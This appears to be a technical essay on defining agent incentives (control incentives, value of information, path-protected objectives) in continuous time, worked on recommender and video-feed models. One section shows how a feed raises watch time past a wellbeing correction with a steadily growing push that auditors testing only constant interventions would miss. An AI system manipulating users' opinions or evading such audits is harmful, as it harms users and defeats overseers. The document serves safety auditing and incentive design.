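Many diagrams in the incentive literature have a node labelled "user's opinion", with no time specified. Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* that such nodes make a causal graph ambiguous. Their example is the graph aspirin → headache. The missing arrow from headache to aspirin might mean that headaches never lead people to take aspirin, which is false. Or it might mean only that a headache can't affect a pill taken earlier, which is trivially true.

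One proposal is to define each variable by the times it refers to and by how it combines the values at those times, for example as an average. One such *composite* variable causes another if its value at some time causes the other's value at some time. Since causes precede effects, a loop between two variables requires at least one of them to cover several times. If the last time of one variable always comes before the first time of the other, the order of time prevents a loop. Otherwise, to rule one out, the modeller has to argue that the influence in one direction doesn't exist. This is easy for solar flares and power cuts, because power cuts can't cause flares, but posts and opinions usually influence each other.

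The choice of times can reverse an arrow. In another of their examples, sleep affects coffee drinking over a short period, but over a longer one coffee also affects sleep. They remove the loop by splitting sleep into two variables, one before the coffee and one after it. They admit that this can be difficult when variables interact at high frequency, as stock prices do.

Composite variables can also produce a graph with a directed path from one variable to another that it doesn't affect. Suppose aspirin at time 0 cures a headache at time 2, and a different headache at time 8 keeps someone off work at time 10. If "headache" is the average over times 2 and 8, the graph is aspirin → headache → absence, even though aspirin has no effect on absence. Reisach and colleagues point out that a standard discovery algorithm, given only the independencies, would draw an arrow backwards in time, from absence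 to headache.

When a node averages over time, a graph can meet the path criterion for an incentive even though no model of the system has that incentive. If a doctor prescribes aspirin and cares only about attendance, the graph meets the criterion for a control incentive on the average headache. But the headache that aspirin cures isn't the one that causes the absence, so no dose can change attendance by way of headaches. In the discrete theory, a graph that meets the criterion has at least one model with the incentive. With an averaged node, this guarantee applies only to models in which the average itself is the cause. The same problem can arise with a daily average of opinion if the effect of the platform's morning posts wears off before the evening, when most people click.

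### When a system at rest has a causal graph

Mooij and colleagues give a reason for not attaching a time to every variable. A causal graph can describe how fixing some variables changes the values the others eventually settle at. Their example is a row of masses connected by springs, with friction and both ends fixed. If the springs are identical, each mass comes to rest midway between its neighbours. Moving one mass and holding it there shifts the resting positions of all the others, so each mass affects its neighbours and they affect it. The graph therefore has loops, but they don't represent a sequence of events.

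This is compatible with Reisach and colleagues' position, since "after everything has settled" specifies a time. But it restricts the interventions to those that last until the system settles.

A differential equation yields such a static model if it is *structurally stable*. This means that, for each variable, the system settles at a single resting state from every possible start when that variable's direct causes, and perhaps some other variables, are held constant. The variable's resting value is then a function of its direct causes, and this function is its structural equation. If structural stability also holds after an intervention, then intervening on the differential equations and finding the static model gives the same result as finding the static model first and intervening on that.

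For the noise-free recommender with constant content, the static model is O = A and C = O. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* describes such models as compressed representations of the underlying dynamics. Different dynamics can have the same static model, so two recommenders with identical static graphs may differ in how much they gain from moving opinions within a day.

Some systems never settle. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a standard model of rabbits and wolves, whose populations rise and fall forever. Other systems settle at a level that depends on where they started. For example, if the ends of the row of masses are free, the total momentum depends on its starting value. Mooij and colleagues leave such cases open.

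A new calculation shows that a recommender can have the same problem. Suppose the feed gradually matches its content A to the click rate C, while the user's opinion O follows the content and the click rate follows the opinion, so that A' = C − A, O' = A − O and C' = O − C. These rates of change add up to zero, so A + O + C never changes. If the content starts at 0.9 and both the opinion and the click rate start at 0.3, all three settle at 0.5. The static equations A = C, O = A and C = O are satisfied by any common value, so they don't determine the 0.5.

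The equation A + O + C = 1.5 could be added to the model, but it holds only while nobody intervenes. If an experimenter holds the opinion at 0.8, the content and clicks also settle at 0.8, and the sum becomes 2.4. An ordinary structural causal model cannot include an equation that belongs to no particular variable and stops holding when someone intervenes on any of them. A *causal constraints model* can, because it lists the interventions under which each equation holds. Without the extra equation, the static model of this feed correctly predicts the result of fixing any variable, but not what happens when nobody intervenes.

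### Noisy systems and snapshots

With continuing noise, a system settles into a stable distribution rather than at a single point. A snapshot of that distribution may contain no causal information. Cinquini and colleagues discuss an example by Janzing and others in which X is fresh noise at every step, and Y is half of the previous X plus its own noise. X causes Y, but their values at any one step are independent, because Y depends on the previous X and not the current one.

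To solve this, they add up each variable's deviations from its mean over a long period and divide by the square root of the number of steps. For stable vector autoregressions, they prove that these scaled sums have the same long-run distribution as a linear structural causal model with the same graph, both before and after an intervention. In the example, the static model is Y = 0.5X plus noise. If both noises have variance 1, the correlation between X and Y is 0.45 in the scaled sums and 0 in the snapshots.

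The method allows the same two kinds of lasting intervention as in continuous time: a constant push, such as an extra annual tax of 300 euros per household, and a pull towards a target, such as a central bank's target for an interest rate. It tracks the effect at every step as well as in the long run. But it starts from an autoregression, so any effects of sampling on the data carry over to its results. If the autoregression were fitted to daily measurements of the chain, the static graph would also contain the extra arrow from content to clicks.

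### Effects that disappear at rest

A system with a built-in correction can return to its old level after a lasting disturbance. This is called *perfect adaptation*, and the disturbance's influence does not appear in any static model. Boeken and Mooij mention the same problem for sampled data. If A affects B, but B adapts perfectly between two measurements, the sampled graph has no arrow from A to B.

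The following example is a new calculation. Let x be the number of hours by which a user's daily watch time exceeds a target. A video feed introduces autoplay, a push d that would add one hour a day if nothing opposed it. A wellbeing feature applies a correction u, which keeps decreasing for as long as watch time is above the target:

x' = u + d − x

u' = −x/4.

If x and u start at 0 and d switches from 0 to 1, the solution is x = t·e^(−t/2), where t is in days. Excess watch time peaks at 0.74 hours after two days and falls to 0.001 hours, about three seconds, after twenty days. The correction u falls from 0 to −1 and cancels the push from d.

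At rest, the second equation becomes x = 0, so u = −d. The push now appears to affect the correction but not the watch time, even though it reaches the correction only through watch time. Mooij and colleagues' construction doesn't give a structural causal model here. They note that structural stability requires each variable to appear in its own equation, and u doesn't appear in the equation for u'. If someone holds watch time half an hour above the target, the correction decreases forever and has no resting value.

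Whether the feed has a control incentive on watch time then depends on when it collects its payoff. If it earns money only from watch time on day 20, autoplay gains it three seconds. If it earns money from every hour watched, autoplay gains it four hours in total, which is the area under the curve. A static analysis would miss this gain, nearly all of which comes in the first twenty days.

The feed can do better still by increasing its push by 0.1 every day. Watch time then settles at 0.4 hours (24 minutes) above the target and stays there as long as both the push and the correction can keep growing. A constant push has no lasting effect, so an auditor who tests only constant interventions, however large, would conclude that the feed can't permanently raise watch time. For control incentives, the set of alternative actions therefore has to include policies that change over time.

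### Causes that don't correlate with their effects

Corrections of this kind also mislead anyone who infers causes from correlations. Suppose that, in the same model, the push d comes from outside and follows a smooth yearly cycle, as the weather might. The correlations between variables measured at the same time are then as follows.

| Pair | Causal relation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Push d and watch time x | d directly affects x | 0.07 |
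| Watch time x and correction u | Each directly affects the other | 0 |
| Push d and correction u | d affects u only through x | −0.998 |

The strongest correlation is between the two variables with no direct link. The correlation between x and u is exactly zero, and this doesn't depend on the yearly cycle. Since x = −4u', the product x·u is −2 times the rate of change of u². The average rate of change of any bounded quantity goes to zero over a long period, so x and u are uncorrelated for every disturbance under which u stays bounded.

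Comparing different times helps because a high x predicts a fall in u, but local independence fails here too because the correction has no noise of its own.

An experiment with the wellbeing feature switched off works better. If engineers hold u at 0, a constant push of 1 raises watch time by 0.99 hours within five days, and the increase lasts. An auditor who suspects that a correction is hiding an influence can disable the correction and repeat the test. The result shows what the feed could do without the correction, which may be far more than it can do with it.

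## Control incentives when a single action lasts no time

A control incentive compares the agent's actual choice with an alternative, but a recommender that adjusts its content continuously never makes one separate choice. *Agent Incentives* mentions that a series of decisions can be reduced to a single one by assuming a fixed policy for all the later decisions. The continuous version is a *pulse*, in which the recommender holds a different action for a short time h and then resumes its usual policy. But the incentive shrinks as the pulse gets shorter.

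### How the incentive disappears

The chain A → O → C runs from content to opinion to clicks, with drifts A − O and O − C as before. If the payoff is total clicks with no end date, the optimal policy is again A = 1 throughout. The alternative is to set A = 0 for h days. In a new calculation, the loss from this alternative builds up as follows.

1. During the pulse the opinion falls behind, and at the end of it the opinion is lower by 1 − e^(−h), which is very close to h for a short pulse.
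2. After the pulse, the gap in the opinion shrinks by a factor e^(−u) over u days. Added up over all time, the gap comes to exactly h.
3. The click rate follows the opinion with a delay, and its gap also adds up to h.

The noise is the same in both courses of events, so it cancels. Holding A at 1 instead of 0 is therefore worth 1 for a day, 0.042 for an hour and 0.00001 for a second. (Total clicks grow without limit either way, but the difference between the totals settles at h.)

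The whole loss passes through the opinion, and the whole loss also passes through the click rate. In the notation of the discrete definition,

E[U − U_{O_d}] = E[U − U_{C_d}] = h.

As h shrinks to zero, the two sides of the definition become equal, and the recommender has no control incentive on anything. The same happens whenever actions affect only the drifts and the best attainable payoff varies smoothly with the state. The definition therefore fails the test against trivial verdicts when it is carried over to continuous time in this way.

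The problem arises only for actions that the agent can change at any moment and that have an effect only while they last. A feed that refreshes every ten minutes holds each ranking for ten minutes, so the modeller can use that duration and apply the discrete definition unchanged. A push notification that raises the opinion by 0.1 at once has that full effect however little time it takes to send.

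### The same collapse in reinforcement learning

A form of this problem also arises in reinforcement learning. Many learning methods estimate an *action value* Q(x, a), the expected payoff from taking action a in state x for one step and then following the usual policy. The *state value* V(x) is the expected payoff from following the policy throughout. Q(x, a) − V(x) is therefore the effect of a one-step pulse on expected payoff.

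Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that with steps of length δt, Q and V differ by an amount at most proportional to δt. Over one step the state moves by its rate of change times δt, and a smooth value function can change only by a similar amount. In exact continuous time, Q equals V for every action, so it can't be used to tell which action is better.

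Leemon Baird had described the collapse informally in the 1990s and proposed a remedy, the *rescaled advantage* (Q − V)/δt. Tallec and colleagues proved that this quantity has a limit that still distinguishes between actions. If some other policy is strictly better than the current one, the limit is positive in at least one state for the action that the better policy takes.

Yanwei Jia and Xun Yu Zhou developed the corresponding limit for noisy systems, the *q-function*. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data*, write it as

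q(x, a) = r(x, a) + b(x, a)·∇V(x) + ½ Σ(x, a):∇²V(x) − βV(x).

Here r is the payoff rate, b is the drift, β is the discount rate, and ∇V lists the marginal values (how much V rises per unit increase in each variable). The third term accounts for noise and, with a single variable, equals half the squared noise strength times the second derivative of V. If q is positive, a short pulse of action a would raise the expected payoff, and the size of q is the gain per unit of time.

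The q-function adds up an action's effects through every route, so it is not yet a control incentive. Suppose favourable posts displace adverts, which costs the platform A² per day. The optimal content is then A = ½. Switching to A = 0 loses 0.5 per day through the opinion and regains 0.25 from adverts, so q is −0.25. Switching to A = 0.6 gains 0.1 through the opinion and loses 0.11 from adverts, so q is −0.01. Near the optimum the two effects almost cancel, so an auditor who looked only at q would miss the remaining incentive to raise the opinion.

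### What short steps do to learning

The collapse matters in practice because a learning system estimates Q with some error. Once that error exceeds the tiny differences between actions, the estimated ranking is mostly noise. Tallec and colleagues trained a standard method, DDPG, on simulated control tasks with various step lengths. As the steps got shorter, its performance fell on two walking robots and became more erratic on a pendulum. Their own method, which learns V and the rescaled advantage separately, was fairly robust on the pendulum and on two of the three walking robots. It was not clearly robust on the third, where they suspect the value function has jumps.

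Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, but short steps harm them too. In *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, Park, Kim and Kim (2021) prove that in noisy environments the variance of the basic gradient estimate grows at least in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the step length. In their method, the policy chooses an action and a region around the current state, then holds the action until the state leaves that region. They tested it on eight simulated robots with steps from 0.0005 to 0.05 seconds, and performance mostly did not degrade as the steps got shorter. At the shortest steps, the method needed about 17.6 times fewer decisions than Tallec and colleagues' method. This kind of policy is useful for incentive analysis because its actions have real durations that don't depend on the modeller's time step.

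Yao and colleagues show that the rescaled quantity takes more data to estimate over shorter intervals, because estimating a rate means dividing a small, noisy change by a small time. In one of their tests, the best possible payoff is 2. With 2,000 samples, their method fell short of that by 0.003 on average when samples covered intervals of 0.02, and by 0.817 when they covered intervals of 0.0001. With 10,000 samples, the best interval they tried was 0.3.

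In another test they balanced a pole on a simulated cart, using training data in which each action lasted 0.12 seconds. When the controller acted at that same interval, ordinary action values kept the pole up for 5.4 seconds on average and the new method for only 1.2. When the controller could act 100 times as often, ordinary action values kept it up for 3.2 seconds and the new method for 8.9. In this test, the ranking based on rates carried over to a different step length much better than the ranking based on action values.

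*Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (Nguyen, 2026) identifies two further problems. First, the usual training error compares successive value estimates. Over a short time u, its predictable part is proportional to u and its noise to √u, so the squared error is mostly noise. Second, the usual update replaces V with the highest Q, which barely changes V when every Q is close to it. Nguyen's method instead moves V in small steps in the direction given by q. On a stock trading task with decisions 1 to 20 minutes apart, it made about $21,000 in a quarter from an initial $100,000, nearly twice the profit of the next best method.

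If engineers shorten the time steps of a recommender that learns action values, it may stop steering opinions simply because it has stopped learning. The optimal policy still steers them, and a method that learns rates could find that policy.

### Averages and whole distributions shrink at different speeds

A control incentive concerns expected utility, but an agent may also care about risk. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) defines pulses for stochastic differential equations and studies the whole distribution of payoffs. The average effect of a pulse shrinks like its duration h, but the distance between the payoff distributions with and without the pulse can shrink more slowly, like √h.

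In the illustration, one action leaves the state still, and the other moves it with drift 10 and noise of strength 1. The payoff is the state added up over 10 units of time, and the usual policy never moves the state. Taking the moving action for a short time h changes the payoff by about 100h on average, with a standard deviation of about 10√h. At h = 0.01, both equal 1. At h = 0.0001, the average is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1.

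No single divisor works for both the average and the spread. As h shrinks, dividing by h keeps the average at 100 but makes the spread grow without limit, while dividing by √h keeps the spread at 10 but sends the average to zero. Wiltzer and colleagues compared both choices in simulated options trading, and the √h version did best at all but the two lowest trading frequencies, even though the goal was the highest average return. Their result concerns estimation from noisy data, so h is still the right divisor for a definition based on expected utility. In the recommender, the two scales coincide because its content shifts the payoff by exactly h whatever the noise.

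### Three ways to restore the incentive

The table compares three repairs on the chain A → O → C when content is set to 1 instead of 0. The first two rows assume no end date, and the third assumes a payoff collected over one day.

| Repair | Incentive on a variable | Opinion O | Clicks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse rate | The pulse's effect by way of the variable, divided by h | 1 per day | 1 per day |
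| Drift split | The variable's marginal value times the action's push on its drift | 1 per day | 0 |
| Single decision | The effect, by way of the variable, of changing the content all day | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The pulse rate stays closest to the original definition. It still compares E[U_{X_d}] with E[U], but divides the difference by h before letting h go to zero. The original definition also requires a decision context with positive probability, whereas here the rate only has to be non-zero on a set of contexts that together have positive probability.

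The pulse rate uses the full equations, so it can be informative inside a loop, where the path criterion is not. The popularity score from the previous section lies on a directed path from content to clicks, but the optimal policy shows favourable content whatever the score is. Changing the score's course therefore has no effect, and its pulse rate is 0.

The rate also measures how strong the incentive is at each moment. If the platform stops counting clicks in τ days, the rate for the opinion is 1 − (1 + τ)e^(−τ). This is 0.96 with five days left, 0.26 with one day left and 0.0008 with one hour left. The rate falls because a late change in opinion has little time to produce clicks.

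Dividing by h doesn't always give a finite number, however. Tallec and colleagues' proof assumes a smooth value function, and they point out that at a jump even a short action can have a sizeable effect. A user on the verge of cancelling a subscription may be such a case. The rate can also be infinite at a kink in the value function. Suppose a platform earns more the closer a user's final opinion is to neutral, and the opinion stays still unless provocative posts make it fluctuate with noise of strength 1. If a neutral user sees such posts for a time h, the expected final distance from neutral is 0.80√h. Divided by h, this is 3.9 per day for an hour-long pulse and 234 for a one-second pulse. The ratio grows without limit as h shrinks, so the incentive is present but its rate is infinite. If opinions always fluctuate a little, the value function has no kink before the final moment, and the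 rate is finite.

### Which variable gets the credit

The drift split divides the formula for q by variable. Content appears in the opinion's drift, A − O, and one unit of extra opinion is worth one unit of clicks, so the opinion's share is 1. The click rate's share is 0 because its drift, O − C, doesn't include content. These shares add up to the total gain, whereas the pulse rates for O and C add up to twice the gain.

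This approach disagrees with the discrete theory. In a one-shot model with the same chain, clicks have a control incentive because the decision affects utility through them. Worse, the opinion's share depends on how finely the modeller describes the system. Suppose content first changes the user's attention M, with M' = A − M, and the opinion then follows attention, with O' = M − O. Attention now gets a share of 1 and the opinion gets 0. The shares stay the same even if attention adjusts within a second, in which case the opinion behaves almost exactly as it did in the model without attention. An auditor could therefore remove the reported incentive on opinions by adding a variable to the diagram. The pulse rate for the opinion, by contrast, is 1 in both models.

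For noisy systems, the split must also include the third term of q. In the earlier example, dO = −O dt + (1 + A) dW, content changes only the size of the fluctuations, so the drift's share is 0. Suppose the payoff is the squared distance from neutral, added up over time. Raising A from 0 to 1 raises the squared noise strength from 1 to 4, so with V = O²/2 plus a constant, the noise term gives a gain of 1.5 per day.

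The drift split is still useful for finding the variables that an action affects directly, because a designer could cut off the influence there. But it is too sensitive to the choice of diagram to define which variables an agent has an incentive to control.

### Treating the whole course as one decision

*Agent Incentives* describes the single-decision setting as adequate for modelling the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions. One can likewise treat the recommender's policy, or its whole content path, as a single decision. The effect on clicks then doesn't vanish, because the alternative lasts as long as the original. Setting the content to 1 instead of 0 for a day adds 0.104 to that day's clicks. The whole increase passes through both the opinion and the click rate, so both variables have a control incentive, as in the discrete theory.

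This repair needs an end date or discounting, because otherwise a permanent change of content produces an unlimited number of extra clicks. The repair also doesn't show when the incentive arises, but the pulse rates do. Adding them up over the day gives the same 0.104, of which 84% comes from content shown in the first twelve hours. The sum matches exactly because the equations are linear. If opinions became harder to move as they approached an extreme, the effect of a whole day's content could differ from the sum of the pulse rates.

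If the decision is the content path, nothing that happens during the day can change the content, so the popularity score can't affect later clicks and can't have a control incentive. If the decision is the policy, the score can still affect later content. For a recommender that uses the score as its memory, we can therefore find an incentive to influence the score only by treating the policy as the decision.

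A single decision can also produce a gain that does not show up in pulse rates. In the earlier example of a video feed with a wellbeing feature, switching autoplay on permanently adds four hours of watch time in total. With no end date, though, every pulse of autoplay has a rate of 0, because the correction it triggers eventually removes exactly as much watch time as the pulse added. Setting an end date reconciles the two results. With τ days left, the pulse rate is τe^(−τ/2), which is 0.74 with two days left and 0.0009 with twenty. Most of the gain comes from autoplay in the last few days, before the correction has offset it, and postponing the end date postpones the gain. A pulse rate should therefore always be reported with its horizon.

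### Protecting a whole path

The control incentive also serves as a design target. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political beliefs. They call these parts *delicate*. Their proposal is to train the agent on only those effects of its actions that bypass the delicate part Z. For an action a and a default action ā, the objective is

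U_{a, Z_ā},

the utility if the agent takes action a but Z develops as it would have under ā. The agent then has no control incentive on Z.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, which is worth 10, and the long route is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. With the person's position protected, the agent takes the long route, but it still uses the short one if the person happens to fall in. In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, protecting preferences slowed their drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the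 protected part to be *stable*, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm.

In continuous time the protected variable is a path, and the modeller has to decide when the default path starts. In the following new example, content A affects clicks directly as well as through the user's opinion O. Users click more if posts match their opinion, so without noise the click rate C follows C' = O − (A − O)² − C. The opinion starts at 0.4, the default content is balanced at 0.5, and the payoff is one day's clicks.

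| Objective | Content, start to end of day | Opinion after a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clicks | 0.69 to 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Opinion path fixed in the morning | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Opinion path recalculated at every moment | 0.40 throughout | 0.40 |

The ordinary recommender shows content that matches the user's opinion less closely in order to raise that opinion. If engineers compute the default path once, in the morning, the recommender matches its content to the opinion the user would have had with balanced content. By evening that opinion is 0.46, but the user's actual opinion is 0.43, so the content doesn't match it. Recalculating the path from the user's actual opinion at every moment removes the mismatch.

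With continual recalculation, the default action stops mattering because it would last only an instant before the usual policy resumed, although a default *policy* that runs for the whole horizon can still matter. The objective then ranks actions by the drift split without the protected variable's own term, and with the marginal values of all other variables computed while the protected variable's path is held fixed. Dropping the term is not enough to remove the incentive. In the model with attention, the opinion's term is already 0, so dropping it changes nothing, and attention keeps its full value of 1 because it moves the opinion. Holding the opinion's path fixed reduces the value of attention to 0, which removes the incentive.

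A weakness of recalculation is that it accepts every past change as the new starting point. Many learning systems explore by taking a random action with some probability at each step. Tallec and colleagues prove that as the steps shrink, this randomness averages out to a steady effect. If the recommender picks random content 10% of the time, with an average of 0.5, the opinion in the example moves from 0.40 to 0.46 in ten days. The recommender has no incentive to cause or correct this drift.

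### Comparing two worlds at once

In the objective U_{a, Z_ā}, the user sees content a but has the opinions that the default content ā would have produced. When the two routes from content to clicks are otherwise separate, an experimenter can still evaluate this objective by taking opinion paths from users who saw ā and estimating how such users would respond to a. This method fails if an intermediate variable affects utility both through the protected variable and by another route.

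Farquhar and colleagues note that for this reason, experiments can't in general determine such effects beyond a single time step. Suppose the recommender reacts to clicks. An early click changes later content, which affects later clicks both directly and through the user's opinion. The objective then depends on two values of the same user's early clicks, the value under content a for the direct route and the value under ā for the route through the opinion. No experiment can show both in the same user. Continuous time removes the single-step exception, since even a short interval is long enough for clicks to change the content and for the content to change opinions.

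Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a simulator to run both courses with the same noise. But the answer then depends on the simulator being right about individual noise paths. Sokol and Hansen's example showed that two equations can give the same distribution of outcomes in every case, with and without interventions, but different results for what would have happened to a given path.

Statisticians who study mediation have an alternative called *separable effects*, which goes back to James Robins and Thomas Richardson. It splits the action into components that someone could set separately. They use the example of a cigarette without nicotine, which would separate the effects of nicotine from those of the rest of the smoke. For a feed, the components might be a post's slant, which moves opinions, and its presentation, which attracts clicks. The platform would keep the slant at its default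 and optimise only the presentation. The effect is then defined within a single world, so an ordinary randomised experiment can measure it, even over a long period and when clicks affect later presentation.

However, the split has to be real. If a catchier headline makes people read more of a slanted article, presentation changes opinions too. The experiment still has a clear result, but that result no longer excludes influence through opinions. The advantage over the two-world objective is that the platform can check for this effect by varying only the presentation and measuring opinions.

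### Value of control needs a limit

By contrast, the value of control, the gain from also choosing a variable's rule, can be infinite in continuous time. In the discrete theory, this gain is always finite because each variable has finitely many values. In a stochastic differential equation, the agent could choose a drift large enough to push the opinion or the click rate to any level, so every variable with a positive effect on clicks has an infinite value of control.

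The table gives the gain in one day's clicks for the original recommender without noise, if O and C both start at 0 and the content is 1.

| Limit on the controlled variable | Control of opinion | Control of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Infinite |
| At most 1 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| At most 1, with at most 1 per day of extra drift | 0.10 | 0.37 |

A limit on size alone makes the gain finite, but it lets the opinion jump to 1 at the start of the day, which no real influence could achieve. A limit on speed prevents the jump and reduces the gain by more than half. With a limit on speed alone, the gain is proportional to the limit. If the payoff depends on fluctuations, as when a platform profits from strong opinions of either kind, the modeller must also limit the strength of the noise.

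These limits affect the size of the incentive but not whether there is one, since in this example any permitted push, however weak, produces some gain. Comparisons between variables are less reliable because "one unit per day" means something different for an opinion and for a click rate. Rescaling the opinion to run from 0 to 100 would change the comparison. The limits should therefore come from evidence about the system, such as how fast people's opinions have moved in past campaigns.

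## Information incentives when observation never stops

Control incentives concern what an agent gains by affecting a variable, while value of information and response incentives concern how the world influences the agent.

### Adding a sensor

In a causal influence diagram, one finds the value of information of a variable by drawing an arrow from it to the decision and checking how much the best attainable utility rises. In continuous time, the policy at time t may depend on a record F(t), a filtration. Adding the arrow means replacing F(t) with a larger record G(t), which also contains the new variable's past up to t. The value of information is then

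sup E[U] over policies that use G − sup E[U] over policies that use F.

The formula uses "sup", the least upper bound, because there may be no best policy. In mathematical finance, *A white noise approach to insider trading* (2015) already describes an insider as a trader whose portfolio may depend on a larger filtration than the market's own.

In a new calculation, suppose that a user's opinion O fluctuates around neutral, following dO = −O dt + dW, whatever the feed shows. The platform loses (A − O)² per day, where A is the content shown, so the recommender should always set A to its best estimate of O. If the recommender observes nothing, it sets A = 0 and the platform's long-run average loss is 0.5 per day. If it observes a click rate that follows dC = (O − C) dt + dW_C, with independent noise, the loss falls to 0.414. If it observes the opinion itself, the loss is zero. Observing the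 opinion is therefore worth 0.5 per day to a recommender with no other information and 0.414 to one that already observes the clicks.

An observation can be valuable even if it lasts only an instant, unlike a pulse of action. If the recommender has no other information, a single exact observation of the opinion is worth 0.25 in total, because the estimate stays useful for about a day.

The discrete definition excludes variables downstream of the decision. In a feed that reacts to its users, that would rule out almost everything. But content shown after noon can't affect a user's opinions up to noon, so a policy choosing that content can use those opinions without creating a cycle. Likewise, a calorie recommender that updates its advice every day can use the user's fitness so far.

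### Comparing the past with later utility

The graph criterion for value of information checks whether an observation is separated from later utility given the decision and the other observations. This criterion can give the wrong answer on a summary graph.

Suppose that strong opinions in either direction lead to more clicks, the payoff U is total clicks, and the recommender observes only the clicks. The graph is the loop A → O → C → A, plus an arrow C → U. The whole path of C determines the payoff, so both d-separation and σ-separation imply that the opinion has no value of information. But the recommender gets the most clicks by pushing users further in the direction they already lean, and the click rate doesn't show which direction that is. Without a sensor for the opinion, it has to try one direction and observe how the click rate changes, and it loses some clicks whenever it tries the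 wrong direction first.

The criterion fails here because it conditions on future clicks, which no policy has when it acts. It should instead compare the variable's past up to t with the utility collected after t, given the agent's action and the recorded pasts up to t. This requires a time-split graph with a cut at t, in which the path from earlier opinion through later opinion and later clicks to later utility stays open. Local independence is too narrow a test because it concerns only the next instant, and information may increase utility much later.

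*Agent Incentives* proves the discrete criterion in both directions. One direction is that a variable has no value of information in any model if the graph separates it from later utility. This direction largely carries over to continuous time. Boeken and Mooij prove that separation in a time-split graph implies independence, provided that responses are Lipschitz and the noise in separate intervals is independent. The rest of the argument is a new sketch, not a published theorem, and has three steps.

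1. Take a single decision at time t, with the later policy fixed. By independence, the expected later utility of each action is the same whatever the variable's past was, so the agent can ignore that past.
2. With finitely many decision times, repeat this from the last decision backwards. The separation must hold at each of them, and the agent must remember its own observations and actions.
3. A policy that acts continuously is covered if policies with finitely many changes can come arbitrarily close to its payoff.

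Policies that jump, such as "push in the direction the user leans", violate the Lipschitz condition, so they need a separate argument.

The other half of the claim is that if the graph leaves a route open, at least one model with that graph has positive value of information. This is unproved in continuous time. Even in the discrete case, showing that an open route allows dependence isn't enough, because a variable can be correlated with utility without changing which action is best. The discrete proof therefore constructs a model in which the observation matters. A continuous-time proof would need a similar construction that also meets the conditions for a unique solution. Until there is one, an open route means only that the graph can't rule out value of information.

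### When information is worth an infinite amount

In a discrete model with finitely many outcomes, information always has a finite value. Pikovsky and Karatzas (1996), in *Anticipative portfolio optimization*, studied an investor for whom its value can be infinite. The investor divides their wealth between a safe asset and a stock whose price is driven by a Brownian motion W, and wants to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth at time 1. An insider also knows the value of W(1) from the start.

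To the insider, the noise is partly predictable. At time t it still has to cover the distance W(1) − W(t) in the remaining time 1 − t, so it has a drift of

α(t) = (W(1) − W(t)) / (1 − t).

D'Auria and Salmerón (2018) recount in *A short note on "Anticipative portfolio optimization"* that the insider's gain over an ordinary investor is half the expected integral of α(t)². The expected value of α(t)² is 1/(1 − t), so the gain up to time 1 − δ is ½ ln(1/δ).

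| Time left, δ | Gain in expected log wealth | Equivalent to multiplying initial wealth by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 3.45 | 32 |

The gain grows without limit as δ shrinks. Near the end, the insider knows how far the price will move in the very short time left, and bets ever larger sums on that move.

Imprecise knowledge has a finite value. Ankirchner, Dereich and Imkeller (2006), in *The Shannon information of filtrations and the additional logarithmic utility of insiders*, prove that the gain in expected logarithmic utility equals the Shannon information that the insider's knowledge carries about the market's whole course. If the insider knows W(1) only up to a normally distributed error with standard deviation κ, the gain is ½ ln(1 + 1/κ²), which is 0.35 for κ = 1 and 2.31 for κ = 0.1. The answer to a yes-or-no question adds at most ln 2, or 0.69,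 the same gain as from doubling one's initial wealth. This covers the case that Pikovsky and Karatzas had left as a conjecture, in which the insider knows only whether the final price will fall within a given interval. D'Auria and Salmerón later proved that case by elementary means. An insider who knows W(1) exactly can answer infinitely many yes-or-no questions about it, which is why the gain is then unlimited.

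Ankirchner and colleagues also allow the extra information to arrive gradually. They divide time into steps, add up the information gained in each, and prove that the sum converges to the insider's gain as the steps shrink. So for this kind of utility, the value of information doesn't depend on an arbitrary time step.

Limiting the agent's actions also keeps the value of information finite. In a new calculation, an insider trades a stock with no drift and a safe asset that pays no interest. The insider knows W(1) exactly but can never hold a long or short position larger than their wealth, and the gain is 1.18. The value of information is also finite for a recommender whose content and payoff are both bounded.

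The infinite case also raises the question of whether the definition should let a decision observe future values. The discrete version allows an arrow from any variable that the decision doesn't affect, even one whose value is settled later. A small investor doesn't affect the noise, so W(1) qualifies. If the new record may contain only a process's past, as a real sensor's would, the definition excludes this example. An auditor can still ask separately what the system would gain from a perfect forecast.

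### What continuous watching gives away

Continuous observation can also make a sensor worthless. Suppose an agent watches dX = θ dt + σ dW for one day and knows neither the drift θ nor the noise strength σ. As with the volatile opinion earlier, it can estimate σ² from the squared changes between samples, with a typical relative error of about √(2/n) for n equally spaced samples. The best estimate of the drift is the total change over the day, which has a typical error of σ no matter how many samples the agent takes in between. For σ = 0.1, the errors are as follows.

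| Samples in the day | Relative error in σ² | Error in the drift, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.1 |

An agent with a continuous record can determine the size of the noise exactly, but it remains uncertain about the drift. It has to watch for 100 days to reduce the error in its estimate of the drift to 0.01.

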